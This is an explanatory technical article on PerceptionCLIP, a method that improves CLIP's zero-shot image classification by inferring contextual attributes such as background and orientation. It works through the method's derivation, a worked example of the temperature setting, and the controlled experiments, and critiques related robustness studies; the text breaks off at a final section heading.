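# PerceptionCLIP, contextual attributes and the robustness of zero-shot image classification

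## Why backgrounds mislead CLIP, and how the paper came about

PerceptionCLIP is a method for classifying images with CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into one vector space. Without changing CLIP's weights, the method first uses CLIP to estimate an image's context, such as the background or the object's orientation, and then picks the object's class given that context. An, Zhu and colleagues wanted to reduce CLIP's known dependence on what surrounds an object, which often affects its answer and makes it much less accurate on some kinds of image than on average. They presented the method in *PerceptionCLIP* (2024) at the machine-learning conference ICLR, after a 2023 preprint titled *More Context, Less Distraction*.

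### How CLIP learns and classifies

Image classifiers before CLIP mostly learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled photographs. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used captions instead. They gathered 400 million pairs of an image and its text from the internet, searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 words or phrases and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each.

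CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. At each training step, the team took a batch of N image-text pairs (N was 32,768) and computed the similarity of every image to every text. Only N of these N² pairings are real. Training minimizes a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. The loss doesn't include any information about where the object is. Using any visual feature that helps match pictures with captions lowers the loss, including water if captions about ducks mostly come with pictures of water.

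OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP with different image encoders, or backbones. RN50 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and L is a larger network than B.

To classify a picture, a user needs no labelled examples, only the names of the classes. This is zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}", and CLIP compares the picture with each of the resulting texts. In the notation of An and colleagues, the score of class $y$ for image $x$ is

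$$\text{CLIP}_1(y;x)=\langle \phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(\alpha(y))\rangle .$$

Here $\alpha(y)$ is the filled-in template, $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the two encoders with their output scaled to length one, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The score lies between −1 and 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\ \text{CLIP}_1(y;x).$$

Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as an early ResNet-50 trained on all the labelled photographs.

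The wording of the template matters. A bare "crane" could be a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Captions are also rarely a single word. Replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. The team then wrote 80 templates, among them "a bad photo of a {label}" and "a sculpture of a {label}", and averaged their text vectors for each class:

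$$\bar{t}_y=\tfrac{1}{80}\bigl(\phi_T(\alpha_1(y))+\dots+\phi_T(\alpha_{80}(y))\bigr).$$

The new score compares the image with this average, rescaled to length one:

$$\text{CLIP}_{80}(y;x)=\langle \phi_I(x),\ \bar{t}_y/\|\bar{t}_y\|\rangle .$$

This is called prompt ensembling. The user computes the average once and stores it, so classifying a picture takes no more computation than before. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points from it, and An and colleagues measured a rise from 66.7% to 68.3% with ViT-B/16. Many of the 80 templates describe something other than the class, such as the quality of the photo or the size of the object. Ordinary captions also tend to name an object and a few of its circumstances. An and colleagues started from the observation that the templates already supply context, though unsystematically.

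### A bird in front of water

A classifier might have to label a photograph of a duck in front of a lake as either "waterbird" or "landbird". The duck itself, with its bill and webbed feet, is the core feature, which determines the class. The background is a contextual attribute, here with the value "water". Lighting and orientation are contextual attributes too. An and colleagues define these attributes as factors that help to produce the image and are causally independent of the class, and draw this as $Y \rightarrow X \leftarrow Z$, with class $Y$, image $X$ and attribute $Z$. Independence is an idealisation for ducks, since they seek out water, but the definition is useful because replacing the lake with a lawn would not change the bird's class.

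Water is also a spurious feature, because it often occurs with waterbirds without making anything a waterbird. It causes trouble because it is quite good evidence of the class. Suppose a test set has four groups, each with one class and one background: 450 waterbirds on water, 450 landbirds on land, 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 900 of the 1,000 pictures right. Its average accuracy would be 90%, its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) would be 0%, and the gap between the two would be 90 points. Waterbirds, one of the test sets on which An and colleagues tried their method, has this four-group structure.

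### Backgrounds in real photographs

Test sets of this kind often paste objects onto backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem occurs in real photographs. Their test set, CounterAnimal, comes from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They collected 300 to 800 recent photos per animal, removed the unclear ones by hand and labelled the backgrounds. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the open dataset LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photos with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

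The same model recognised polar bears 97.62% of the time on snow but only 70.91% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect, because the same model was also used to select the photos. Models not used in the selection provide a fairer test, and they also lose accuracy, though less. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results in per cent, with the drop in percentage points.

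| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (picked the photos) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
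| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ViT-B/16 without captions | ImageNet labels | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row and similar ones that CLIP relies on backgrounds in ways that ImageNet models only partly share. But the ImageNet models also lose at least 7 points of accuracy in every case, so the hard photos may be harder for reasons that have little to do with the background.

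Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, pressed this objection. They blocked CLIP's attention to one region of an image at a time to see which regions its answer depended on, and sorted the errors by region. ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, yet the share they attributed to the background was nearly the same, 6.23% and 7.26%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This method could undercount the effect of backgrounds, since CLIP can rely mainly on the animal and still pick the wrong cat because of the grass. Still, the results mean that the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal is not a clean measure of reliance on backgrounds.

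The same authors then changed the background directly. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different settings, producing 33,000 images. CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on average than on the original photos, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing, which can make pictures look odd in other ways, but the results still strongly suggest that CLIP depends on background.

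There is also a mathematical argument that CLIP's training should produce it. In the simplified world of Wang and colleagues, every picture has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and carries two numbers. One stands for the object and varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma_{inv}^2$. The other stands for the background and varies around $\mu_{spu}a$ with variance $\sigma_{spu}^2$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p_{spu}$ and $-y$ otherwise. In training $p_{spu}$ is close to 1, so the background nearly always fits. The authors assume that the background signal is strong, $\mu_{spu}\ge(\sigma_{inv}^2+2)/2$, and less noisy than the object signal. They then prove that on pictures where background and label disagree the error is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, up to a vanishing term, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

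$$\kappa_1=\frac{v+2-m}{\sqrt{v(1+v)^2+(m-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}},\qquad v=\sigma_{inv}^2,\quad m=2\mu_{spu}p_{spu}.$$

As $p_{spu}$ approaches 1, the assumption about signal strength makes the numerator zero or negative, so the error is about one half or more, no better than chance. The proof covers linear encoders and a simplified loss, so it shows how the failure can arise but doesn't estimate how common it is in real models.

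In a companion experiment, the authors fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures in which each class had its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, CLIP's loss gave no real advantage over ordinary supervised training, even with captions that named the colour. This suggests that mentioning the background may not be enough to solve the problem, although these captions were used in training, whereas PerceptionCLIP adds context to the text only when it classifies.

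### Larger models and better data

An obvious remedy is to use a better CLIP model. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found smaller drops with larger backbones. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. More data alone helped little, but filtering the data helped a lot, as the DataComp row in the table shows.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models and reached a partly different conclusion. Besides ImageNet, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object (such as a traffic light or a cow) correlate with the type of car. The rank correlation between model size and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. For worst-group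 accuracy, it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. The amount of training data correlated with performance more consistently, at 0.59 for ImageNet, 0.57 for CelebA and 0.41 for UrbanCars.

Correlations across so many models can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in backbone size. A larger backbone raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.63 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.22. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. Across the UrbanCars groups, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and second object both fit the car, but only 0.16 when both contradicted it. The researchers infer that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right.

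The two studies disagree on model size and on the amount of training data, probably in large part because their tests differ. CounterAnimal photos have one misleading feature each, and the score is the overall drop in accuracy. UrbanCars photos have two, and only accuracy on the worst group counts. The correlation with data size may also be partly due to models that were trained on very small datasets and do badly at everything.

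They agree more on data quality, but the newer evidence is weaker than it first looks. Sarridis and colleagues report average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars of 78.7% for models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They credit the difference to curation alone, but the two groups of models also have different architectures. Their results allow a closer comparison between DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered selection from the same source. Models trained on either dataset average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered set leads by 81.1% to 52.7%, so filtering seems to remove some shortcuts and leave others.

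CLIP users therefore cannot count on a bigger model to solve the problem. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a paper on finding such associations automatically, still describes image-and-text models as prone to them. An and colleagues took the easier route of changing the text that CLIP compares with the image.

### The paper and its authors

The work appeared under three titles. The group first presented it at an ICML 2023 workshop as *More Context, Less Distraction*, subtitled *Improving Zero-Shot Inference of CLIP by Inferring and Describing Spurious Features*. The August 2023 preprint kept the main title but changed the subtitle to *Visual Classification by Inferring and Conditioning on Contextual Attributes*. For ICLR 2024 it became *PerceptionCLIP*, subtitled *Visual Classification by Inferring and Conditioning on Contexts*. By then, spurious features, the focus of the first subtitle, had become one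 application of a more general idea about context. The abstracts of the workshop paper and the preprint also give different headline results for Waterbirds, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

The later name, PerceptionCLIP, reflects where the authors say they got the idea. They quote a neuroscience textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, on how the brain separates foreground from background before it recognises objects, and propose that CLIP should likewise work out the context first. The comparison with the brain is an analogy, and the evidence for the method comes from its results.

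Bang An and Sicheng Zhu contributed equally and are listed first. They and Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess were at the University of Maryland, and Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi was at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. Furong Huang, who leads the Maryland lab, is listed last, as the senior researcher usually is in machine-learning papers. The paper acknowledges support for the four Maryland authors from the National Science Foundation's programme on fairness in AI, the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, and the defence research agency DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. It also lists faculty fellowships from Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan.

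Huang discussed this line of work, without naming the paper, when she answered questions on Reddit in May 2024. The University of Maryland published her answers as *Computer Science Assistant Professor Furong Huang Answers Questions About Artificial Intelligence*. She said that confidently wrong models are a problem, especially where spurious correlations are involved, and that her group had recently studied how to reduce these "by providing more context to the models". Asked whether the aims of her field conflict, she said that greater accuracy sometimes reduces fairness or robustness, and that researchers should judge a method on several measures.

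## How PerceptionCLIP infers context and then classifies

PerceptionCLIP starts with a prepared list of possible contexts. It computes the class probabilities within each context and averages them, giving more weight to the contexts that are more likely for the image according to CLIP. CLIP can only score how well an image and a text match, so An and colleagues had to turn the contexts into text and the scores into probabilities.

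### Putting the context into words

The derivation keeps the assumption that class and context are causally independent and jointly produce the image, but allows several contextual attributes, $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$. For the duck in front of the lake, $Z_1$ might be the background (land or water) and $Z_2$ the orientation (upright, upside-down or rotated). Each attribute has a short list of values, because the authors observed that CLIP doesn't encode descriptions of continuous quantities well. The later formulas don't enforce the independence of class and context, so if CLIP has learned from captions to link waterbirds with water, its scores will still contain that link.

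People describe the same attribute value in different ways and often leave it out. Hardly anyone writes in a caption that a dog is upright, for example. An and colleagues therefore define an annotation function $\alpha$, which maps each value to a probability distribution over phrasings. For "upright", the phrasings include "upright", "upstanding" and an empty phrase, which is the most probable. Ideally, the distribution would match how people caption photos, but in practice they wrote a few phrasings by hand and averaged them with equal weight. For upside-down photos they used "a photo of a {class}.", "a photo of a {class}, upside-down." and "a photo of a {class}, the photo is upside-down."

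To describe several attributes at once, they join the phrases with commas, as in "a photo of a dog, upright, bright". Write $D_{y,z}$ for a description of class $y$ built in this way, with $z$ standing for all the attribute values together. The average text vector over the possible phrasings is $\bar t_{y,z}=\mathbb{E}[\phi_T(D_{y,z})]$, and the attribute-aware CLIP score of the image is

$$s(y,z)=\langle \phi_I(x),\ \bar t_{y,z}/\|\bar t_{y,z}\|\rangle .$$

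This is the same operation as prompt ensembling, except that it averages only phrasings of the same context, so each combination of class and context keeps its own text vector. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to wording, though An and colleagues report that swapping in a synonym can still change the results noticeably.

PerceptionCLIP also assumes that the true combination of class and context scores at least as high as any other. This is a strong assumption, because if it held for every image, picking the highest-scoring combination would always give the right class (ties aside), and CLIP would have no robustness problem. PerceptionCLIP supports the assumption with average scores over many images, but it can still fail for many individual images.

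### From scores to probabilities

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives an approximate joint probability of class and context:

$$p(y,z\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y',z')}} .$$

The ordinary rules of probability then yield the two quantities that the method needs, the probability of a class within a given context and the probability of the context itself:

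$$p(y\mid x,z)\approx\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}},\qquad p(z\mid x)\approx\frac{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y',z')}} .$$

An and colleagues call this way of estimating the context ClassAttr, because it sums over all the classes. To estimate how likely a water background is, it adds the scores of "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". Their alternative, PureAttr, replaces the class name with a neutral word, as in "a photo of an object, on water", and normalises the scores of these texts alone. They found that the two worked about equally well and used ClassAttr in their main experiments.

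The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, adds a temperature $\tau$ to the estimate of the context:

$$\hat p_\tau(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{y}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y,z')/\tau}},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p_\tau(z\mid x).$$

At $\tau=1$ the estimate is unchanged. A higher $\tau$ flattens it, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, the weights of all contexts become equal. PerceptionCLIP keeps the whole distribution rather than only the most likely context because CLIP often gets the context wrong. A user could also keep only the few most likely values of each attribute, an option the paper mentions but leaves out of the algorithm for simplicity.

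### A worked example

The table works through an invented example, a photograph of a landbird over water, with two classes and two backgrounds. It gives CLIP's scores, multiplied by 100, and the results derived from them.

| Context in the prompt | Score, landbird | Score, waterbird | Probability of landbird in this context | Weight of context, τ = 1 | Weight of context, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
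| on land | 26 | 24 | 0.881 | 0.136 | 0.332 |
| on water | 27 | 27.5 | 0.378 | 0.864 | 0.668 |

At $\tau=1$ the probability of "landbird" is $0.136\times0.881+0.864\times0.378=0.446$, so the method incorrectly predicts "waterbird". At $\tau=3$ the probability rises to $0.332\times0.881+0.668\times0.378=0.545$, and the method correctly predicts "landbird".

The correction came from giving more weight to the wrong background. The bird is over water, and at $\tau=1$ CLIP gave water a fairly high probability. If that probability had been 1, the probability of "landbird" would have dropped to 0.378. So the temperature can improve the classification by making the estimate of the context less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method works by recognising the context.

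Raising $\tau$ can also introduce errors. The algorithm uses only the four scores, so if a picture of a waterbird on water had produced the same scores, raising $\tau$ to 3 would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Whether a higher temperature helps depends on which kind of picture is more common among those with close scores. An and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for the best value on each dataset, usually 3 or 5. Choosing $\tau$ this way requires labelled pictures, although the classifier itself needs none.

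### The scale that the formulas leave out

The example multiplies similarities by 100, so 0.26 becomes 26. The printed formulas omit this step and exponentiate the raw inner products, which can never exceed 1. CLIP itself scales similarities by a number learned in training before turning them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped this number at 100 because larger values made training unstable. OpenAI's released code returns similarities already multiplied by 100.

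Using raw scores changes the answer in the example. All four exponentials then lie between 1.27 and 1.32. Water gets a weight of 0.506 and "landbird" a probability of 0.502, so the method would answer "landbird" even at $\tau=1$. The weights would already be so close to equal that a temperature could barely flatten them further.

The example commands in An and colleagues' public code set a temperature but don't mention a scale. Their results are more informative. They report that adding the correct context to the prompt raised the probability of the right ImageNet class by 1.5 percentage points on average. Raw scores could not produce such a rise. Even if the right class scored a perfect 1 and the other 999 classes all scored −1, its probability would be only

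$$\frac{e}{e+999\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.73\% .$$

That measurement must therefore have used scaled scores. The main algorithm very probably did too, because otherwise the choice between temperatures of 1 and 10 would hardly have mattered. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed formulas could get a noticeably different classifier.

### When the two steps become one

With ClassAttr and $\tau=1$, the sum over classes appears in the denominator of $p(y\mid x,z)$ and again in the numerator of $p(z\mid x)$. It cancels:

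$$p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y',z')}}=\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y',z')}} .$$

The remaining denominator is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which class wins. The whole algorithm reduces to

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z e^{s(y,z)} .$$

For each class, this adds up the exponentiated scores of all its prompts, without estimating the context. In the example, "landbird" gets $e^{26}+e^{27}$ and "waterbird" gets $e^{24}+e^{27.5}$, which is larger. At other temperatures the sum has an extra weight for each context, and with PureAttr the terms don't cancel. The cancellation matters in practice because An and colleagues' example commands for Waterbirds use ClassAttr with $\tau=1$. Their example commands for ImageNet set $\tau$ to 3.

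PerceptionCLIP notes that the one-step sum closely resembles prompt ensembling. It suggests that ensembling works because combining the 80 templates has the effect of inferring the context and then conditioning on it, though it was not designed to. The preprint concludes that further reweighting of the templates is unnecessary. This fits poorly with the paper's own use of the temperature, since a $\tau$ other than 1 also reweights the prompts.

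The scale also causes a problem for the explanation. Ensembling averages the text vectors before comparing them with the image, so each template has the same weight for every image. Summing exponentials gives more weight to prompts that fit the particular image, by an amount that depends on the scale. For raw scores, $e^{s}$ is nearly a straight line over the narrow range that the scores occupy, so the sum ranks classes almost as their average score does. This is ensembling apart from the final rescaling of the vector, but the weights are nearly equal, so the method barely infers any context. With scores multiplied by 100, a prompt whose similarity is 0.01 higher counts $e\approx2.7$ times as much. The method then does infer context, but it no longer matches ordinary ensembling. An and colleagues say that such differences in implementation have minimal impact on performance, so this may matter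 little in practice, but the equivalence can't explain much about ensembling.

At a still larger scale, the best-fitting prompt would dominate each class's sum. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), which presents a method for finding spurious correlations automatically, uses this limiting case as its classifier. The classifier pairs each class with every spurious feature found and keeps only the highest similarity per class. In the bird example, it would compare 27 with 27.5 and predict "waterbird", as PerceptionCLIP does at $\tau=1$.

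### Where an improvement can come from

The law of total probability limits what inferring the context can achieve. For exact probabilities,

$$\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)=p(y\mid x).$$

The left side is the two-step method, and the right side classifies the image directly. With exact probabilities they always agree, because the context estimate comes from the same image and so adds no information. Knowing the true background from another source, such as the camera's location, would add information.

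So any gain must come from errors in CLIP's probabilities. Richer prompts may approximate $p(y\mid x)$ better than "a photo of a landbird" does. The temperature may also help, because it alters CLIP's estimate of the context, a deliberate departure from the law of total probability.

CLIP's probabilities are inexact. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* tested zero-shot CLIP across different prompts, datasets and architectures and found it miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. This leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee any, because a model that is overconfident by the same factor everywhere still puts the classes in the right order.

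For the prompts to help, class and context also have to interact in the text vector. Suppose the vector for "landbird, on water" were just a class part plus a context part, $a_y+b_z$. The score would be

$$s(y,z)=\langle\phi_I(x),a_y\rangle+\langle\phi_I(x),b_z\rangle ,$$

and adding "on water" would raise every class's score by the same amount. The class probabilities would then be identical in every context, and neither the context estimate nor the temperature could change the answer. In the invented example, replacing "on land" with "on water" raises the score of "landbird" by 1 and that of "waterbird" by 3.5, and the whole effect depends on this difference.

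An and colleagues suggest that joining phrases with commas works well because CLIP treats text much like a bag of words, with little attention to order. If CLIP went further and simply added up the words' vectors, a context phrase would add the same term to every class's score, so it would be useless apart from small effects of rescaling. They guess that the image vector mixes object and background, and that naming the background in the text accounts for that part of the vector, so that the object determines the class. This is plausible, but for the same reason it also requires some interaction between class and context.

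### Human vision and chains of thought

An and colleagues took their analogy with human vision from Kandel and colleagues' textbook *Principles of Neural Science*, which describes three levels of visual processing. The brain first picks out contrast, colour, orientation and movement. It then analyses the layout of the scene and separates foreground from background, and finally it recognises objects. An and colleagues also quote the textbook's point that how people interpret an object depends on the other features in view.

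PerceptionCLIP shares the general idea that context bears on recognition, but little of the process. CLIP's image encoder runs once and produces one vector that mixes the duck with the lake. Both steps compare this vector with different texts, and neither separates the duck from the lake. The steps don't really have an order either, since ClassAttr must score all the classes before it can estimate the context, and at $\tau=1$ there are no separate steps. The textbook's point about context also fits CLIP's original failure quite well, because CLIP's interpretation of a bird already depends on its surroundings.

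The PerceptionCLIP paper also compares its method to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The paper acknowledges that CLIP can't reason in steps by itself and that the procedure leads it through them. The two methods are similar mainly because both produce an intermediate result that people can read and override. However, a language model computes something new with each word it writes, and may write a step that nobody listed in advance. PerceptionCLIP uses a fixed set of contexts and usually spreads its weight over all of them, whereas a chain of thought would commit to one.

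The inferred context is still useful because users can read it. If the method assigns a high probability to "on water" for a bird in a meadow, the user has a clue to what went wrong. An and colleagues list this as an advantage over the one-step version, although users of that version can also calculate the context afterwards if they have stored the individual scores.

### Choosing the attributes

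Someone has to write the list of contexts that PerceptionCLIP uses. For ImageNet, An and colleagues asked GPT-4 to summarise the attributes in Radford and colleagues' 80 templates, then added orientation, background and tool (pencil, pen or digital tool) themselves. This gave 11 attributes, each with 2 to 10 values. "Condition", for example, can be normal, cool, nice or weird. These words come from the templates and describe hardly anything visible.

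For other datasets, PerceptionCLIP uses attributes based on prior knowledge of the images. The attributes for CelebA's celebrity portraits are gender, age and race. For Waterbirds, it starts with "on land" and "on water", the two backgrounds that define the dataset's groups, and adds nine more, such as "in forest" and "on a branch". Including those two backgrounds gives the method a large hint. *Think Twice*, a later paper on making zero-shot CLIP more robust, objects that existing methods often rely on prior knowledge of the spurious correlations, which users may not have.

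An and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of attributes. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, they searched the public dataset LAION-400M for similar images and sampled about 200 of their captions. They gave these to GPT-4 with worked examples and asked for at most five attributes, each with up to three values plus an empty one for captions that don't mention the attribute. They also asked that the values not overlap with the class names. The resulting attributes gave accuracy close to that of the hand-picked ones, but some are odd. "Geographical feature" has the values "island", "ul." and "street", and "ul." looks like the abbreviation for "street" in Polish or Russian addresses. "Structure type" includes "residential" and "commercial", although EuroSAT has classes for residential and for commercial buildings. These values plainly depend on the class, although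 the derivation requires them to be independent of it. An and colleagues say that GPT-4's attributes are not always appropriate and suspect that the retrieved images differ too much from EuroSAT.

### What it costs to store the combinations

As with prompt ensembling, a user computes the text vectors once and reuses them for every picture. The number of stored vectors, however, is the number of classes times the number of values of every attribute:

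$$|\mathcal Y|\times|\mathcal Z_1|\times\dots\times|\mathcal Z_m| .$$

ImageNet needs 1,000 vectors with a single template or with prompt ensembling. Adding nine values for image quality and four for condition raises this to 36,000. ViT-B/16 uses 512 numbers per vector, so at four bytes per number these vectors take up about 74 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Adding perspective and background, with four values each, brings the total to 576,000 vectors. Combining all 11 attributes would take 8.3 billion vectors, or about 17 terabytes.

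PerceptionCLIP must also compare each picture with every stored vector, and preparation takes longer because CLIP must encode several phrasings for each combination. According to An and colleagues, storage limits the number of attributes in practice. They suggest a beam search, which would keep only the most promising attribute values, but leave it to future work.

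## Controlled tests of whether context in the prompt helps

PerceptionCLIP can improve on CLIP only where CLIP's own probabilities are wrong, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether describing the context improves the answers. An and colleagues first tested this on images with a known, artificial context.

### Pictures with a known alteration

Nearly all ImageNet images are upright, normally lit and of ordinary quality, and captions rarely mention these properties. An and colleagues therefore used test images altered in 13 ways. They made eight of the alterations themselves, such as flipping, rotating and brightening. The other five (noise, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression) came from ImageNet-C, a public set of corrupted ImageNet images.

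PerceptionCLIP then compared prompts, using ViT-B/16. For a flipped picture of a dog, the plain prompt was "a photo of a dog". The correct context added "upside-down", the wrong context added "upright", and the random context added characters such as "iaYo5n0Dli7". In the self-inferred condition, CLIP itself estimated how well the correct and wrong descriptions each fit the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the alterations, and the average gain over the plain prompt across all 13.

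| Alteration | Plain | Random | Wrong | Correct | Self-inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 51.17 | 52.02 | 52.19 | 52.48 | 52.54 |
| Brightening | 60.81 | 62.04 | 60.94 | 61.41 | 61.28 |
| Noise | 14.16 | 14.88 | 14.75 | 15.66 | 15.68 |
| Fog | 37.61 | 38.40 | 38.00 | 39.31 | 39.34 |
| Average gain, all 13 | – | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Correct context did better than wrong context on all 13 alterations, by about 0.6 points on average, and better than random characters on 12. The reported average gain is higher for self-inferred context than for correct context only because of an arithmetic error. The 13 individual gains for correct context average 1.19, not 1.16.

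Wrong and random context also beat the plain prompt by more than half a point, probably because every condition with context averaged three phrasings per class, including the plain prompt, whereas the plain condition used only one. So about half of the gain from correct context doesn't depend on the context being right.

The other half does. If CLIP's text vectors simply added a class part and a context part, as one might suspect, "upside-down" and "upright" would give almost the same accuracy. They don't, so class and context must interact at least a little.

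Flipping the pictures lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 15.6 points, from 66.72%, and the correct description recovered only 1.3 of those points. The benefit did not grow when An and colleagues combined two alterations. Accuracy was 0.44 points higher with the correct description than with random characters on flipped pictures with inverted colours, and 0.10 points higher on distorted greyscale ones.

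### How well CLIP recognises the context

PerceptionCLIP must estimate the context itself. To test how well CLIP can do this, An and colleagues altered half of the images and had it choose between two descriptions, such as "upright" and "upside-down". The ClassAttr method, which sums over the class names, was correct 74.28% of the time, and the PureAttr method, which uses a neutral word such as "object", was correct 73.83% of the time. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. ClassAttr's accuracy ranged from 57% for brightening to 89% for fog.

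Choosing between two descriptions is an easy version of the task. In *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) altered photos from the captioned collection Flickr8k and had CLIP choose among 27 descriptions. ViT-B/16 was right 3.50% of the time, while guessing would give 3.7%. The test was also hard because some alterations were mild and several descriptions differed only in the angle of rotation. But PerceptionCLIP also chooses among many contexts, since the four attributes that did best individually on ImageNet make 576 combinations.

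Anis and colleagues also found that ViT-B/16 scored an altered picture higher with a caption that mentioned the alteration than with the original caption in 99.57% of cases. They did not try captions that mentioned a false alteration, so this result does not establish that the model recognised the alterations. When they kept the caption that mentioned the alteration and compared pictures, the altered picture scored higher than the original only 40.87% of the time. Extra words seem to raise CLIP's score to a large extent whether or not they are true. An and colleagues' measurements are partly consistent with this. On the flipped pictures with inverted colours, random characters raised the similarity (multiplied by 100) by 2.84 and the correct words by 4.86. Wrong words raised it by only 0.88, however, so CLIP's score does depend partly on what the words mean.

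### Heatmaps of birds

An and colleagues also tested whether naming the background makes the classification depend more on the bird. They used Grad-CAM, which estimates how strongly each region of an image affects a chosen output and draws the result as a heatmap. The output here was the probability of the correct class.

On the Waterbirds test images, PerceptionCLIP outlined each bird with the segmentation model Segment Anything, averaged the heat per pixel inside and outside the outline, and rescaled the two averages to add up to 100%. With ViT-B/32, the bird's share was 62.8% without context, 66.3% with the correct background in the prompt, 62.6% with the wrong background and 62.3% with random characters. These shares compare average heat per pixel, not total heat. Without context, the average pixel on the bird had about 1.7 times as much heat as the average background pixel, and with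 the correct background in the prompt it had about 2.0 times as much.

Since wrong and random text had no such effect, longer prompts alone can't explain the rise. But CLIP computes the same image vector whatever the prompt, so mentioning water doesn't change how it processes the picture. The heatmap estimates which regions affect the comparison between this vector and the texts. It can't show whether CLIP would still recognise the bird on another background, which a researcher could test by replacing the background.

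Grad-CAM is also a doubtful tool for vision transformers like CLIP's. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which proposes a replacement, reports that Grad-CAM explains CLIP's vision transformer poorly and highlights unrelated points. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, found that the technical meaning of the heatmaps varies between adaptations of the method. The rise of 3.5 points is therefore weak evidence that CLIP relies less on the background.

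### Accuracy on unaltered test sets

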